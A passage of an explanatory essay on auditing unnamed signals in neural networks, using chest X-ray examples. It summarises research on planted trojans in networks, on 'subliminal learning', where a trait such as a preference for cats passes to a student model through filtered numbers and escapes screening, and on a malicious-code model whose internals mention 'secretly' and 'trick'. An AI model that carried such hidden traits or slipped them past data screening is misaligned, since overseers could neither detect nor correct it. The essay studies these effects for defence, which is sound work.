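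He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the signal and the class are associated, equalising the overall averages must either destroy the linear evidence for the class or leave the signal linearly detectable within at least one class. They propose equalising the averages within each class instead. In the example, that turns every cat into (1, 0.8) and every dog into (−1, −0.8), so the points still distinguish cats from dogs but give no information about the signal beyond what the class implies.

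One test of LEACE, a method for erasing concepts from a model's representations, used 19,237 chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so 1,253 of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while a version that works within each class lowered it only to 0.865. Someone who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with a neural network, with an AUC of 0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the within-class version. Chest tubes are easy to see and already have a name, so naming the signal would not have solved these problems. An auditor studying a brittle signal could avoid the correlation by adding the signal to X-rays at random and fitting the erasure formula to those images.

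### Watching for the conditions that cause errors

A formula also lets the auditor monitor a signal after the hospital starts using the network. In the running example, the square of the signed sum averages 100,000 when the pictures contain the pattern. If a new scanner leaves the pattern out, the average falls to 10,000. The auditor can detect this drop from twenty pictures without knowing their correct labels.

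The auditor can then estimate the damage. If there are two equally common classes and the network follows the signal in 20% of pictures, a signal that becomes random will make about 10% of all its answers wrong. The auditor cannot use this formula to warn anyone before the pictures arrive. A source label such as "works only with this manufacturer's scanners" is more useful for that, even if nobody can write down the pattern the scanners leave.

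### Testing auditors with planted signals

Researchers can test auditing tools by planting a signal in a network and seeing whether people can find it with the tools. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer when a trigger appears. They tried 16 attribution tools and 7 tools that synthesise features without a data set. They argue that tools that depend on a particular data set are poorly suited to finding unknown faults, because those faults may involve features that the data set lacks.

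The triggers were interpretable to humans by design, because the benchmark measures whether a tool helps people discover them. Like the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, it is therefore easier than a test with an unnamed signal would be. A tool could recover most of a trigger that looks like static and still fail such a test, because nobody would recognise the result.

A benchmark for unnamed signals could compare the recovered pattern directly with the planted one. In the running example, two random lists of 10,000 signs have a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. A recovered list that had a correlation of 0.2 with the planted list would still look like static, but the match would be far closer than chance would produce. Adding the recovered list at 0.06 per pixel would raise the signed sum by 120, a fifth of the increase from adding the planted list.

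### A trait with a name and a carrier without one

A language model can learn from a signal that is hard to name, even when the signal's effect is easy to name. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and others first reported in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, in some cases it answers "cat" far more often than it did before training.

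People can read the numbers but cannot see "cat" in them, so screening the data by meaning misses whatever carries the preference. This also happens when the data are not numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that preferences for animals passed through eight further tasks, although both fixed rules and another language model had screened the data. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), faithful paraphrases of ordinary text carried a preference for dolphins, which rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

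The effect is less dependable than these results suggest. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer. In one Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 20.8% at rank 8. That share reached at most about 20% when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that it is typically absent when all the weights are trained. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer with the original method in only one of four models.

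Researchers have nonetheless found ways to locate the carrier without describing it in words. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and others traced it to the places in the data where teacher and student would predict different next tokens (words or parts of words), and hiding those places during training eliminated the effect. This description is exact, but only for a particular pair of models. Nief and colleagues also found that at ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned correction accounted for most of the preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) describes using such results to screen training examples, by ranking them according to their position along a learned direction.

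A source label may be the most practical defence. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. That works only if the auditor thinks to test for the right trait. It may also have to cover more than models of the same kind, because *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post, reports transfer between different models when the teacher wrote prose with a favourable attitude to its subject. (Some of that attitude may have remained readable after filtering.)

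### Representations a model is not ready to put into words

Researchers can sometimes use a language model's own vocabulary to label its internal states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and others (2026) look for states that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. They calculate how a small change in a middle layer's activations h would change the final layer's activations, then average the result over a thousand texts to get a matrix J. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

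The J-space is the part of the activations that a few such words can account for. Most of the model's features lie outside it. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. An auditor who read only the words would therefore miss much of what produces the model's answers.

People may still be able to name a feature that lies outside the J-space, however. The method covers only concepts that the model can express in a single token, and people may have a good description for a feature that the model is not disposed to mention. For example, researchers have found features that track the length of a line of text in characters. The results also concern language models, so we cannot infer from them what share of an image classifier's features people could name.

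### Explaining the signal to the person it affects

An engineer may be satisfied to learn that a network's answer depends on "direction 417", because they can measure that direction, erase it and check whether the network gets worse. But a patient who waited for hours because the network marked their X-ray as routine will want to know whether the reason was medically relevant and true of them.

Wong and colleagues mention two practices that address such questions. Lenders give applicants the "principal reasons" for a decision, and some explanations offer recourse, a change that would lead to a better outcome. A patient can't dispute "direction 417" as a reason or learn from it what to change. A source label might let them do either. If the direction responds to portable scanners, the patient can object that the choice of scanner shows nothing about their lungs, or ask for another X-ray.

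Even a full formula could mislead a patient here. Counts of pixels at each grey level are an exact, easily computed signal, but a patient could not learn from the formula alone that those counts can reveal race. A wrong label would be worse. If someone had labelled the direction "clear lungs" because its top X-rays all showed clear lungs, the patient would get a reassuring but false explanation. The label would be wrong in much the same way as "dog" is for a brittle signal that accompanies dogs.

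A trial could support the hospital's use of direction 417 even if nobody can name what it represents. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the strength of trials without fully knowing how they work. If patients did better on average when the network used the direction than when it didn't, that would be a good argument for the hospital's policy. But the result may not apply to this patient if the signal comes from the scanner and the trial did not include the scanner model that took their X-ray. Nobody could raise that objection without knowing where the signal comes from.
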